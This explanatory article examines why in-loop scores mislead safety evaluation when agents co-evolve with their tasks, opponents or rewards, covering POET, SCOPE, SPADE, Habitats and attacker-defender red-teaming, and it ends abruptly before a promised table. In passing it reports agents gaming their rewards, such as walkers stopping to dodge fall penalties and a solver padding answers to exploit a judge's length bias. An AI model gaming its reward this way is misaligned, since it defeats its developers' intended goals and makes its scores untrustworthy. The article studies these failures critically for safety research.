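# Evaluating the safety of AI agents whose objectives and training environments evolve with them

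## What does it mean for agents, objectives and environments to evolve together?

In machine learning, co-evolution is training in which two or more of the agents, opponents, environments, objectives and evaluators change in response to one another. The term comes from biology, where predators and prey shape one another over generations. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the field that breeds programs by mutation and selection, have used the idea since the early 1990s. Developers of language models adopted it much later, and several systems published in 2026 have a model write its own training tasks while it learns to solve them. Co-evolution complicates safety testing because test results are normally informative when the test stays the same while the agent changes. When both change, it is less clear what a good result shows.

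An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts on it and observes what happens next. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a simulated obstacle course, a Go board, or a set of software tools with a database behind them. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it. The objective is what the training steers the agent towards. It is usually a reward, a number that the agent receives for a step or for a whole attempt. The evaluator assigns this number, and may be a formula, a program that checks answers, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or a second model acting as judge. The score is the evaluator's output, usually averaged over many attempts.

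In ordinary training, a person writes the environment and the reward, and only the policy changes. In Bipedal Walker, a common practice task, a simulated two-legged robot earns points for moving forward across a strip of ground and loses them for falling. The designer may have chosen the reward badly, and agents often find unintended ways to collect points. But a score of 150 last week can still be compared with a score of 250 this week, because the ground and the scoring rules are the same.

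The most familiar departure from this is to let the opponent change. In self-play, an agent learns against copies or versions of itself, or on tasks they set. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, facing a stronger opponent each time it became stronger. The rules and the definition of a win never changed, though. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of practice at beating someone at Go will produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics, so the environment, and eventually the reward, must change too. They wanted open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and different results without a fixed final goal.

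### POET, step by step

The POET algorithm keeps a list of pairs. Each pair holds one obstacle course and one walker, a small neural network that steers the Bipedal Walker robot. The list starts with one pair, a flat course and a walker with random weights. The program then repeatedly makes new courses out of old ones, trains each walker on its own course, and tries walkers out on one another's courses.

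A course is a short list of numbers that set the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps and the roughness of the ground. To make a new course, POET copies an old one and slightly changes some of the numbers, for example by adding 0.4 to the width of the gaps. It copies only courses whose walker already scores 200 or more, which generally means that the walker can reach the far end. The new course starts with a clone of the parent course's walker, and POET keeps the course only if that clone scores between 50 and 300 on it. Below 50 the course is too hard to be worth training on yet, and above 300 it is too easy. Among the courses that pass, POET gives priority to those whose numbers differ most from those of earlier courses. In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses at a time and dropped the oldest to make room for new ones.

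The program trains each walker with a method called evolution strategies. It makes 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's weights, runs each version on the course, and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored well. The reward formula is the same on every course. At each time step the walker receives 130 times the distance it gained in that step, minus small penalties for tilting its body and straining its motors. A walker that falls loses 100 points and its attempt ends. A walker solves its course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

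POET also transfers walkers between courses. At regular intervals, it tests all the other walkers on a given course, both as they are and after one training step there, and replaces the course's current walker with the best of them if that one scores higher. For example, the walker on the original flat course had learned to shuffle on bent legs, which is good enough on flat ground, and 3,000 further iterations of training did not change its gait. Its clone on a child course kept stumbling over small stumps, and after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course. With equal computation, the upright gait scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the bent-legged one.

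Wang and colleagues tested how much these parts of POET matter. They took three of POET's hard courses and trained new walkers on them directly, five times each. The best scores on the three courses were only 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A control with the same computing budget raised the difficulty in small steps towards a chosen course. It often solved the easier target courses but failed on the harder ones. Without transfers, POET never solved a course in the top difficulty class.

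POET's scores of 309 and 349 can be compared directly because both come from the same flat ground. But a walker that scores 230 on flat ground and one that scores 230 on a course full of wide gaps have very different abilities. And because POET admits only courses on which some walker scores between 50 and 300, the scores in the list can stay in the same range through a ten-day run while the walkers become far more capable. Wang and colleagues met this problem when analysing their results, since an algorithm with no target set in advance is hard to compare statistically with anything else. They used a measure that POET could not change, grading courses by the size of their obstacles relative to a published version of the task. A course reached the top class only if its stumps, gaps and roughness were at least 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the published values, respectively.

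### Searching without a target

POET's preference for unfamiliar courses descends from novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took much further by ignoring the objective altogether. Their algorithm records what each candidate did (in the maze experiments, simply where the robot ended up) and compares it with the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. The novelty score is the average distance to the *k* most similar behaviours,

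$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th nearest neighbour. Candidates with high scores reproduce, and those above a set level enter the archive. On a maze with dead ends close to the goal, a search that rewarded nearness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and random selection in 4. Novelty search succeeded in 39. It does badly where newness is cheap. When Lehman and Stanley took away two outer walls, a robot could earn novelty by wandering off into empty space, and only 5 runs in 100 reached the goal (rewarding nearness managed 2). Since the archive grows, the same behaviour earns a high score at its first appearance and a low one later. That is fine for steering a search, but the number has no bearing on whether the behaviour is good or dangerous.

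Minimal criterion coevolution also replaces ranking with a pass mark that every candidate must meet to survive. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes this criterion as the minimal task an organism must complete before it can reproduce. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) evolved mazes together with neural networks that run them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze in the population, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. The mazes became more complex and the networks kept up, in a single run, without an archive or any measure of novelty. Wang and colleagues designed POET to fix two weaknesses in this method. Once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve the maze well. The algorithm also discards any maze that no current network can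 solve, even if a little more training would make it solvable. Minimal criteria are still used in AC/DC, the system in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which evolves language models together with tasks. It discards models that produce gibberish and tasks that no model in the population can solve, so a model's survival shows little more than that it doesn't produce gibberish.

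### What can move

Rewards and judges can evolve, as can opponents and courses. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves reward programs, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes evaluators that co-evolve with the agents they score. The systems differ considerably in which parts they keep fixed.

| What changes along with the agent | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
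| Opponents | AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go and the definition of a win |
| Environments | POET, by Wang and colleagues | The reward formula and the robot's body |
| Objectives | Habitats, by Bolouri and colleagues | The physics of the environment |
| Evaluators | *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* | The search objective, but only within each epoch |

The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* covers the field in a similar order, starting with agents that adapt to one another, then environments that adapt to agents, and finally systems whose mechanism of evolution also evolves. It lists evaluation and safety among the open problems.

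### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models have extended this kind of search well beyond walking robots, because they can write a training environment as a computer program. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in two roles. As designer, it writes a complete environment in Python, including the starting state, the effect of each action and the code that assigns the reward. As solver, it attempts the environment, sometimes with a hint it wrote as designer and sometimes without. Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the shared weights for both roles.

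The difficulty lies in what to pay the designer for. Pay it when the solver succeeds and it can write trivial tasks; pay it when the solver fails and it can write impossible ones. SPADE pays for the difference the hint makes:

$$r_D(e) = \bar r_A(e \mid h) - \bar r_A(e),$$

the solver's average reward in environment *e* with the hint *h*, minus its average without. The difference is large when a task is feasible but the solver cannot yet manage it alone. It shrinks to nothing when the solver has mastered the task, and also when the task is hopeless. Liu and colleagues use it as a cheap estimate of regret, the gap between the best score achievable in an environment and the score the agent gets there. In the system as they ran it, this estimate makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the solver's win rate falls between 40% and 60%.

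That win rate is an in-loop score, which the training computes on its own current tasks and uses for selection. By design it is a weak measure of progress, so Liu and colleagues also ran external tests, which the search neither changes nor uses for selection. On eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning, the average score of a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model rose from 50.2 to 58.3. The best competitor, which trained on a fixed collection of environments written by people, reached 53.0. When the designer wrote tool-use environments instead of games, the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9. The gains were uneven. Scores on competition mathematics changed by about a point, and most of the improvement came from puzzles that resemble the training games.

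Adaptation seems to matter here. A fixed pool of environments from a stronger model, GPT-5.5, gave only about a third of the gain. When SPADE's designer received no training and had no memory of past environments, the average fell to 40.5, nearly ten points below the untrained model, although this experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. In another run, without the documents that normally give it its subject matter, the designer at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. A small flaw in these comparisons is that each figure comes from whichever checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) did best on the same eight benchmarks, so the benchmarks influenced which checkpoint was reported even though they weren't used in training.

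SPADE's tasks come with code that checks the answer, but *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) deals with open-ended tasks, such as research summaries and plans, which have no single right answer. It starts with three copies of one model, called the Challenger, the Solver and the Judge. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia document and writes a task based on it. The Solver never receives the document, so it has to search for the material it needs to answer. The Judge, which stays frozen throughout, writes a short list of criteria from the document and marks each one as met or not met. The Solver's score is the share of criteria it meets. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver's average score is 0.5, and zero when that average is 0 or 1.

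After three iterations, the average over eight open-ended benchmarks rose by 5.4 to 10.4 points, depending on the model, roughly what the same models gained from training on about 9,000 curated prompts. GPT-5.4-mini, rather than the frozen Judge, graded the benchmarks. On their project page, Kwan and colleagues also report a six-iteration run with one of the models, Qwen3-8B, which went from 37.7 to 44.8 with smaller gains at each step.

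The most telling experiment froze the Challenger after the first iteration and let only the Solver continue. Both versions started from a benchmark average of 39.7. Two iterations later, the average was 43.1 with both roles evolving and 40.5 with the Challenger frozen. Yet with the Challenger frozen, the Solver's in-loop score rose to 0.71 because the Solver's tasks had become too easy. With both roles evolving, that score fell from 0.53 to 0.48.

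Kwan and colleagues also removed two safeguards, one at a time. The Judge tends to give longer answers higher marks, so without a length penalty the Solver wrote longer and longer answers until training collapsed. The benchmark average fell to 32.8, below the untrained model's 37.7. Without checks on the tasks, the Challenger drifted into generic questions barely related to the source document, and the average ended at 37.4. A frozen judge therefore adds some stability, but it also has a fixed weakness that the agents can exploit. *J-Zero* (2026) changes that trade-off by letting the judge evolve along with the other two roles.

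### What a safety indicator needs

A training run produces thousands of these scores, and developers will want to use them as evidence of safety, although nobody designed them to measure it. A safety claim is a statement that a given agent or training process stays below a stated level of harm under stated conditions. A score must meet four requirements before it can support such a claim.

A score has to mean the same thing over time. SCOPE's in-loop score does not, because it fell from 0.53 in the first iteration to 0.48 in the third even though the Solver had improved, as the tasks had become harder. POET's scores are comparable over time as long as the walkers are on the same course.

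A safety evaluation has to cover the conditions in which the agent will be used. Co-evolved training draws its tasks from the edge of the agent's current ability, since that is where learning happens, and there is no reason to expect those tasks to match the situations the agent will meet after deployment. POET's walkers, for example, practise on stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground because the numbers that define its environments can describe only those features. Good scores on that terrain are no evidence of how the walkers would do on ice.

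A score used to judge safety has to reflect harm. POET deducts 100 points for a fall, which is something like harm, but it combines that penalty with points for distance. A walker that earns 200 points and then crashes finishes with 100, while one that stops safely in front of the first gap may finish with 18. Anyone who cared mainly about crashes would rank the second walker higher. The reward in SPADE's tool-use environments depends on completing every instruction the user gives, and the reward rule itself deducts nothing for damage done along the way.

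A safety evaluation has to allow a threshold for deciding whether an agent is safe enough. Suppose a developer using SCOPE had required an in-loop score of at least 0.6. The stalled run, at 0.71, would have passed, and the better agent, at 0.48, would have failed. Changing the threshold does not help, because the Challenger's reward pulls the score back towards 0.5 however good the Solver becomes.

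Even when a score meets all four requirements, the claim it supports depends on whether its subject is a snapshot, meaning a single agent frozen at one moment of a continuing search, or the process that keeps producing agents. Enough test runs can settle a claim about a snapshot, such as "This walker falls in fewer than one attempt in a hundred on courses with stumps below a given height." The matching claim about the process is that no walker POET puts on this course will fall more often than that. In each of POET's three main runs, newcomers replaced resident walkers more than nine thousand times, so "the walker on this course" refers to many different networks, and a test of one no longer describes the resident walker after the next successful transfer. A claim about the process has to cover walkers that do not exist yet. Tests on today's walkers bear on it only if there is some reason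 to expect later ones to resemble them, which is harder to assume because POET gives priority to the courses least like those it has already had.

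## Why does a rising score inside the search not show that the agent is getting better or safer?

A score inside the search can rise because the agent improved or because its opponents got easier to beat, and the number looks the same either way. The score of SCOPE's Solver fell even though the model was improving. People who evolve competing robots and programs have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. They have names for the usual ways such scores mislead, and a few tests that partly correct for them.

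### Subjective and objective fitness

In evolutionary computation, fitness is the score that decides which candidates reproduce. Richter (2018), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, distinguishes two kinds. Objective fitness depends on the candidate alone, so identical candidates always receive the same value. Subjective fitness depends on the other candidates it meets, which are also evolving, so an unchanged agent can score 0.9 in one generation and 0.2 a hundred generations later. In a co-evolving system, the in-loop score is a subjective fitness. Objective fitness usually can't be calculated, because that would take a contest against every possible opponent, so an external test serves as a substitute.

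Richter illustrates the difference with a number game, a kind of toy problem from Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. Each player is simply a number, and the higher number wins. The number itself is the objective fitness. The subjective fitness of player *x* is the share of wins against a sample of *μ* opponents *s<sub>i</sub>*:

$$f_{sub}(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} \mathrm{score}(x, s_i),$$

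where the score is 1 if *x* is the higher number and 0 otherwise. A player worth 60 scores 1.0 against opponents worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Against opponents worth 50, 55, 65, 70 and 80 it scores 0.4. The two kinds of fitness agree only if the sample is large and its members are spread evenly over the whole range. Co-evolution works against that, since selection crowds the opponents into one part of the range.

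Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, compared candidates' scores inside the search with their true scores on a problem small enough for exhaustive testing. The candidates were rules for updating a row of nine cells, each on or off, and a good rule can tell whether most of the cells started on. Nine cells have only 512 possible starting patterns, so Yo and de Jong could compute every rule's true score. During co-evolution, 100 rules were tested on just 64 patterns at a time, and the patterns also evolved, gaining fitness when rules failed on them. In the first generation, which was random, the in-loop and true scores correlated strongly. The correlation then declined, and in some generations of individual runs it was negative, which means that rules with higher in-loop scores tended to have lower true scores.

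Co-evolution still found better rules than a search that always used all 512 patterns, given an equal number of tests. A score can therefore guide a search well enough but be a poor measure of the agents' progress. How poor a measure it is depends on the problem and the scoring method. One of the four methods that Yo and de Jong compared kept the correlation consistently higher, and on a second problem the correlation followed no clear pattern.

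### The Red Queen effect

When one of two competing populations scores higher than before, either it has improved or the other has got worse, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. When both scores stay flat, either both populations have stopped improving or both are improving at the same rate. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared species that have to keep adapting because their competitors do to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

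In this invented example, an attacker and a defender each have an ability on a hidden scale. The defender's success rate is 50% plus one percentage point for every point by which its ability exceeds the attacker's. The last column of the table gives the same defender's success rate against a fixed attacker with an ability of 40.

| Stage | Attacker's ability | Defender's ability | Defender's in-loop success | Success against the fixed attacker |
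|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Both have improved | 80 | 80 | 50% | 90% |
| Both have declined | 60 | 60 | 50% | 70% |
| The attacker has declined faster | 30 | 50 | 70% | 60% |

Through the first three stages, the in-loop score stays at 50%, although the defender gets much better and then loses half of that gain. At the last stage, the in-loop score rises by 20 points even though the defender has become worse.

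One fixed attacker is enough to show whether the agent has improved in this example because each side's ability is a single number. In many contests, a single number can't describe a side's ability.

### Cycling

Simione and Nolfi describe a cycle with four strategies. One population starts with strategy A and the other with B, and A beats B. A mutation in the second population then produces C, which beats A, and C spreads. The first population then evolves D, which beats C. But B beats D, so B returns in the second population, and since A beats B, A returns in the first.

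Suppose the winning strategy always scores 80% and the losing one 20%. The first population starts with A at 80%, drops to 20% when C appears, climbs back to 80% by switching to D, drops again when B returns, and climbs again by switching back to A. Each switch raised its score by 60 points, yet after two switches it is playing the same strategy as at the start. Its score against a fixed panel of half B and half C would have stayed at 50% throughout, because A scores 80% against B and 20% against C, and D scores the reverse.

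No ability scale can describe these strategies, because A would have to rank above B, B above D, D above C and C above A, which puts A above itself. Rating systems have the same difficulty because they reduce many contests to one number per player. In *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2018), Richter notes that every solution in each new generation may beat those of the generation before without the newest being better than the oldest. Simione and Nolfi cite the males of the side-blotched lizard as an example of such a cycle in nature.

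Cycles also occur with language models. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and mutate programs for Core War, a game in which small programs share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Each round of the search evolved a new program to beat earlier champions. The researchers counted cycles, meaning trios in which the first program beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. Cycles fell by 77% but did not disappear when each new program had to face the last ten champions instead of only the latest one.

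### Disengagement

Competition provides information for selection only while some candidates win more than others on the same side. If one side wins every match, all its members have the same perfect score and all their opponents have zero, so the scores can't be used to select the better candidates on either side. Researchers call this disengagement.

*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) shows this in a version of the number game. Two populations of 25 individuals, called hosts and parasites, evolve against each other. Each individual is a string of 100 digits, all zero at first, and the individual with more ones wins. An individual's score is its average result against a sample of five opponents. Mutations change digits at random, and a bias setting determines how often a mutated digit becomes a one. With the bias at 0.5 for both, the populations pushed each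 other up to the maximum of 100 ones. Without selection, they would have drifted to about 50.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge then made the game easier for the parasites, with a bias of 0.75 for them and 0.25 for the hosts. Both populations climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every parasite got ahead of every host, so all hosts scored 0 and all parasites scored 1. From there, each population drifted to the level that its mutations favoured, near 75 ones for the parasites and 25 for the hosts. The hosts lost half of what they had gained while their score stayed at 0, and the parasites' perfect score was unrelated to the gains they were still making.

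The remedies keep the search going but make the level of the score even less informative. An older method, which Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe, gives parasites a fitness of

$$f(x, v) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2},$$

where *x* is the share of contests that a parasite wins and *v* is a setting between 0.5 and 1. At *v* = 0.5 the best-rewarded parasites are those that win exactly half the time, and a parasite that wins every contest gets nothing. SCOPE's reward for its Challenger has the same peak at one half. Their own method watches the gap between the two populations' average scores. When the gap widens, it replaces the best members of the leading population with copies of its worst, and does the opposite in the trailing one. Out of 50 combinations of bias settings, this kept the populations engaged in every trial for 38, compared with 12 for an earlier automatic method. It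 does so by throwing away some of the strongest individuals, which is sensible if the aim is a live contest. But nobody should then read the resulting scores as a record of strength.

### Overspecialisation

Even without cycling, agents may keep improving on only the part of the task that their current opponents test. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge call this overspecialisation, and it produces brittle agents.

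The Core War experiments show how brittle a program evolved against a single opponent can be. Kumar and colleagues first evolved one program against each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program could win or draw. Nearly every evolved program succeeded against its own target, yet the average one could beat or draw with only 27.9% of the 294. When Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds with a growing list of past champions, the share of unfamiliar human programs that a new program could beat or draw with rose from round to round. They could know this only because they had kept a collection of human programs out of the search as an external test.

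### Old opponents and future ones

When no such collection exists, a search can still draw on its own history. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, which is improvement against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents. A rising score inside the search is evidence of local progress at best.

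The hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997, is an archive of the best individual from every generation. Later generations must compete against members of the archive as well as their contemporaries. This discourages forgetting, because an agent that can no longer beat an old strategy scores lower. But the archive contains only strategies that the same training run has produced, and agents can overfit to them. According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that Nolfi and Floreano trained this way in 1998 kept improving against the archive but were less effective than robots trained without one. The average score against the archive also isn't comparable over time, because the archive grows with every generation.

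Cliff and Miller proposed a test that is run after training and doesn't affect it. Their "current individual against ancestral opponents" (CIAO) plots pit the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations and show the results as a grid of coloured cells. Under steady progress, each generation beats older opponents more easily than recent ones. Under cycling, a generation does well against some old opponents and badly against others, which produces stripes in the grid. CIAO plots can therefore reveal cycling that the in-loop score hides, and they can establish historical progress, but they can't show how an agent would fare against something new.

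Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament fills in the other half of the grid by adding opponents from later generations. If robots from generation 80,000 do better against the opponents of generation 150,000 than robots from generation 30,000 do, the improvement has carried over to opponents that neither group had met, which is some evidence of global progress. But all the opponents descend from the same two starting populations and may share the same gaps.

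### The predator and prey robots

Simione and Nolfi used these tests on a method designed to produce global progress. Their simulated robots are round, 17 centimetres wide, and move in a walled arena three metres square. A small neural network drives each robot, and evolution sets the network's 442 parameters. A contest between a predator and its prey lasts up to 100 simulated seconds. The sooner the predator touches the prey, the higher the predator's score, and the prey gets one minus that score. Prey have a slightly higher top speed than predators.

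The 80 predators and 80 prey evolve in alternating phases, with one population staying fixed while the other evolves. In each phase, the program sorts the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which agents they do well against, and takes the best opponent from each group as a training opponent. The other 70 are the validation opponents. The program then picks the agent that does best against each training opponent. For 100 generations, each of these ten agents produces a mutated copy, which replaces its parent if it scores at least as well against the ten training opponents.

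At the end of the phase, the program filters out opportunistic gains, meaning gains against the training opponents that come with losses against the rest. It tests the ten evolved agents and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 of the 90, giving more weight to results against strong opponents. Suppose a predator has raised its average score against the ten training prey from 0.3 to 0.5, while its average against the other 70 has dropped from 0.3 to 0.2. Its average over all 80, ignoring the weights, has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.24, so it ranks below its original version despite its higher training score.

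Simione and Nolfi compared this method with two others. The simplified version keeps the filter but drops the weights and chooses the training opponents by average score alone. The "vanilla" version trains all agents against all 80 opponents, with no validation opponents and no filter. They ran each method five times, for 150,000 generations.

With the full method, the scores inside the search were misleading. The predators' average score against contemporary prey fell over the run, even though both populations had become much better, the prey somewhat more so. Simione and Nolfi showed this by testing them against opponents from every 10,000th generation. The final predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey but about 0.6 against the prey of generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against contemporary predators and about 0.9 against those of generation 10,000.

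When Simione and Nolfi tested every generation's robots against the opponents of generation 150,000, predators showed significant gains until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. Five runs per method were too few to detect small gains, so progress may have slowed at those points rather than stopped. The simplified version gave similar figures, 90,000 and 110,000, but its robots did worse against the first method's robots. The vanilla version produced no significant historical or global progress, although it too selected the higher-scoring robots for 150,000 generations.

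They also measured the complexity of the robots' movements from changes in wheel speed, which do not depend on who wins. Complexity increased until about generation 90,000 under the full method and did not change significantly under the vanilla version. Adding an obstacle in the middle of the arena did not change which methods progressed.

The search uses the validation opponents to decide which agents survive, and the opponents themselves evolve, so they are not an external test. They make the in-loop score harder to inflate, but only the later testing, which had no influence on selection, shows that the robots improved.

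The strongest tests use opponents from separate runs, because those opponents have a different history. Nolfi and Pagliuca did this in a follow-up with ten runs for each of four methods, including a hall of fame and a revised version of Simione and Nolfi's filter. All four methods made global progress in the long term, but only the filter did so without periods of decline. The hall of fame did better than in the 1998 result, though the underlying training algorithm was also newer. When the best predators from all 40 runs met the best prey from those runs, the filter's predators averaged 0.57 and the hall of fame's averaged 0.28.

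A developer who has to decide about an agent today cannot run all of these tests. In the master tournament, the newest generation has no future opponents to play until the search continues. Opponents from separate runs are available now, but producing them requires running the search several times. But they share the same arena, robot bodies and scoring rule, so matches against them also do not test the agent in conditions that the designers left out.

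### When the score is an attack rate

Developers of language models now train an attacker model against a defender model and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the defender to misbehave. A falling rate does not show that the defender is getting safer, because the rate is a subjective fitness like the others. On the invented scale from earlier, an attacker of ability 50 has a 40% success rate against a defender of ability 60. If the rate later falls to 10%, the defender may have improved to 90 while the attacker stayed at 50, or the defender may have declined to 50 while the attacker fell to 10. An attacker of ability 70 from outside the training would succeed 30% of the time against the first defender and 70% of the time against the second.

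The failures above can also occur when an attacker and a defender train together. The defender may learn to block this month's attacks but forget how to block last month's, or it may withstand only the one style of attack that the attacker has settled on. An attack rate stuck at zero can be a sign of disengagement, where neither model learns from the other. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attackers' attempts become more alike as training proceeds. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report controlled self-play experiments at OpenAI. The attack rate during training dipped each time the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered as the attacker found new ones, while the defender's robustness on tests kept out of training rose almost steadily.

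Global progress also doesn't show that an agent is safe, even when a tournament establishes it. It is progress at whatever the score rewards, which for Simione and Nolfi's predators was running into other robots. It is also an average over opponents, whereas someone who wants to cause harm will look for an opponent or attack that works. One of the best predators in Nolfi and Pagliuca's study was effective against prey in general, but it spun harmlessly on the spot against one particular prey that moved back and forth.

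## What can we learn by testing every agent on every objective?

That predator's average score didn't show that there was one prey it could not catch. Cross-evaluation keeps such cases visible because it tests every agent in a population against every opponent, environment or objective in it and records each result separately. The master tournament does this with opponents, and Habitats, which Bolouri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, does it with objectives. Habitats scores every agent under every reward program in its population, including those the agent never trained on.

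The resulting table can reveal abilities that an agent's own training score does not. But it grows quickly (30 agents and 30 objectives make 900 entries), so people usually reduce it to one number per agent, and most of the safety problems come from that reduction.

### How Habitats works

Each member of the population consists of a reward, written as a short Python program, and a policy trained on that reward. Training does not use any reward that comes with the environment.

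Bolouri and colleagues used four environments. In Card Sandbox, the agent draws cards numbered 1 to 8, holds one at a time, and can discard it or move it to and from three places on a table. The game has no built-in goal. The other three are standard simulated control tasks: Cart-Pole (a cart with a pole hinged to it), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Cheetah (a running robot). A run starts with three pairs and lasts 15 generations in Card Sandbox, and starts with four pairs and lasts 6 generations in the others.

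In each generation, the program trains a fresh policy on each new reward for a fixed number of steps and keeps older policies frozen. It then runs every policy ten times under every reward and records the average scores in a cross-fitness matrix *F*, where *F*[*i*, *j*] is the score of policy *i* under reward *j*. The diagonal shows how well each policy does on its own reward, and the other entries show how well its behaviour transfers to rewards it wasn't trained on.

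The rewards come from a language model, so their scales are arbitrary. One program might pay 1 point for a sorted table and another 1,000. Habitats therefore rescales each column:

$$\tilde F[i,j] = \frac{F[i,j]-\min_k F[k,j]}{\max_k F[k,j]-\min_k F[k,j]}$$

The best policy in a column gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between.

A pair of a reward and a policy survives if the policy scores higher on that reward than any other policy in the population and also beats a policy that acts at random. Because training is short, a policy trained on a different reward may score higher, in which case the population loses both the reward and its policy.

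Two language-model roles then produce new rewards. The Planner receives the survivors, the matrix and two summary statistics. It chooses how many rewards to add, picks up to three survivors as parents for each, and writes an instruction in plain English. The Mutator turns the instruction into code. One instruction for Cheetah described a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards. If the code fails a syntax check or crashes in a trial run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts.

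The first of the two statistics, Specialist Quality, is the average of the rescaled diagonal. The second, Behavioural Diversity, compares whole rows of the matrix. It is the average cosine distance between them,

$$1 - \frac{f_i \cdot f_k}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_k\rVert},$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the row of policy *i*. Two policies that do well and badly on the same rewards have a distance near 0. Two policies that each score only where the other gets nothing have a distance of 1. The Planner's standing instructions tell it to experiment more boldly when quality is high and diversity is low.

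### What the matrix showed

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two reduced versions of itself. Direct Mutation has no Planner and varies the survivors' rewards. Independent Generation creates every new reward without using earlier ones as parents. The researchers ran each version three times in each environment.

Habitats ended with the most diverse populations, averaging 0.38, compared with 0.22 for Direct Mutation and 0.16 for Independent Generation. Quality differed less, at 0.85, 0.82 and 0.75 in the same order, and over the whole run Direct Mutation had higher quality than Habitats. A stronger language model increased diversity in Card Sandbox, where Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.80, 62% higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model used for the main results.

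The rewards in Card Sandbox also became more complex. An early one, The Sorting Table, rewarded three cards in ascending order. The Stepping Stones also required equal steps between the cards, and The Consecutive Run required each step to be one. Later rewards involved prime numbers and divisibility.

In one of these runs, a new agent trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver, which combined products with evenly spaced sequences. When the program tested it on the other rewards, it beat the existing specialists on four: The Sorting Table, The Stepping Stones, The Consecutive Run and The Divisibility Pair. All four specialists disappeared, and the population's behaviours became less varied. In later generations the Planner and Mutator added new rewards, and the variety recovered.

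This is the best argument for cross-evaluation as a safety tool. The newcomer's own training score showed only that it was good at one arithmetic puzzle, while the matrix showed that it had also picked up four other skills that were not in its reward program. This is only a curiosity with cards, but a developer would want to know about it in an agent with access to real tools.

### Why the scores are relative

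Suppose three policies score 10, 6 and 2 under some reward, and rescaling turns these scores into 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a fourth policy that scores 20 lowers the first policy's rescaled score from 1 to 0.44 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.22, although neither policy has changed. Removing the policy that scored 2 instead would lower the second's from 0.5 to 0.

If the reward in this example belonged to the first policy, that policy is no longer the best on its own reward, so the pair dies. The next generation's matrix then has no column for that reward, even though the newcomer's 20 was the best result on it so far.

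Specialist Quality has the same problem, since it can reach 1 when every policy is merely the best of a poor group. Bolouri and colleagues also counted the distinct policies that beat random behaviour by more than half a standard deviation. In Hopper, the final populations of Direct Mutation had a perfect Specialist Quality of 1.00, but the average number of such policies rounded to zero.

Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that results from different generations are not directly comparable, because the matrix describes a policy by its scores on a set of rewards, and those rewards change from one generation to the next. Each method also generates its own rewards, so even the diversity figures of 0.38 and 0.22 were measured using different rewards.

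Their remedy was an external test. Before evolution began, they wrote ten Card Sandbox tasks, such as sorting cards, collecting triplets and reaching a target sum. They drew 15 policies at random from each method's final survivors, froze them, and trained a small controller to pick one of the 15 at every step. They compared the controller with a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 games. The table gives the share of tasks on which the controller did better, counting ties as half.

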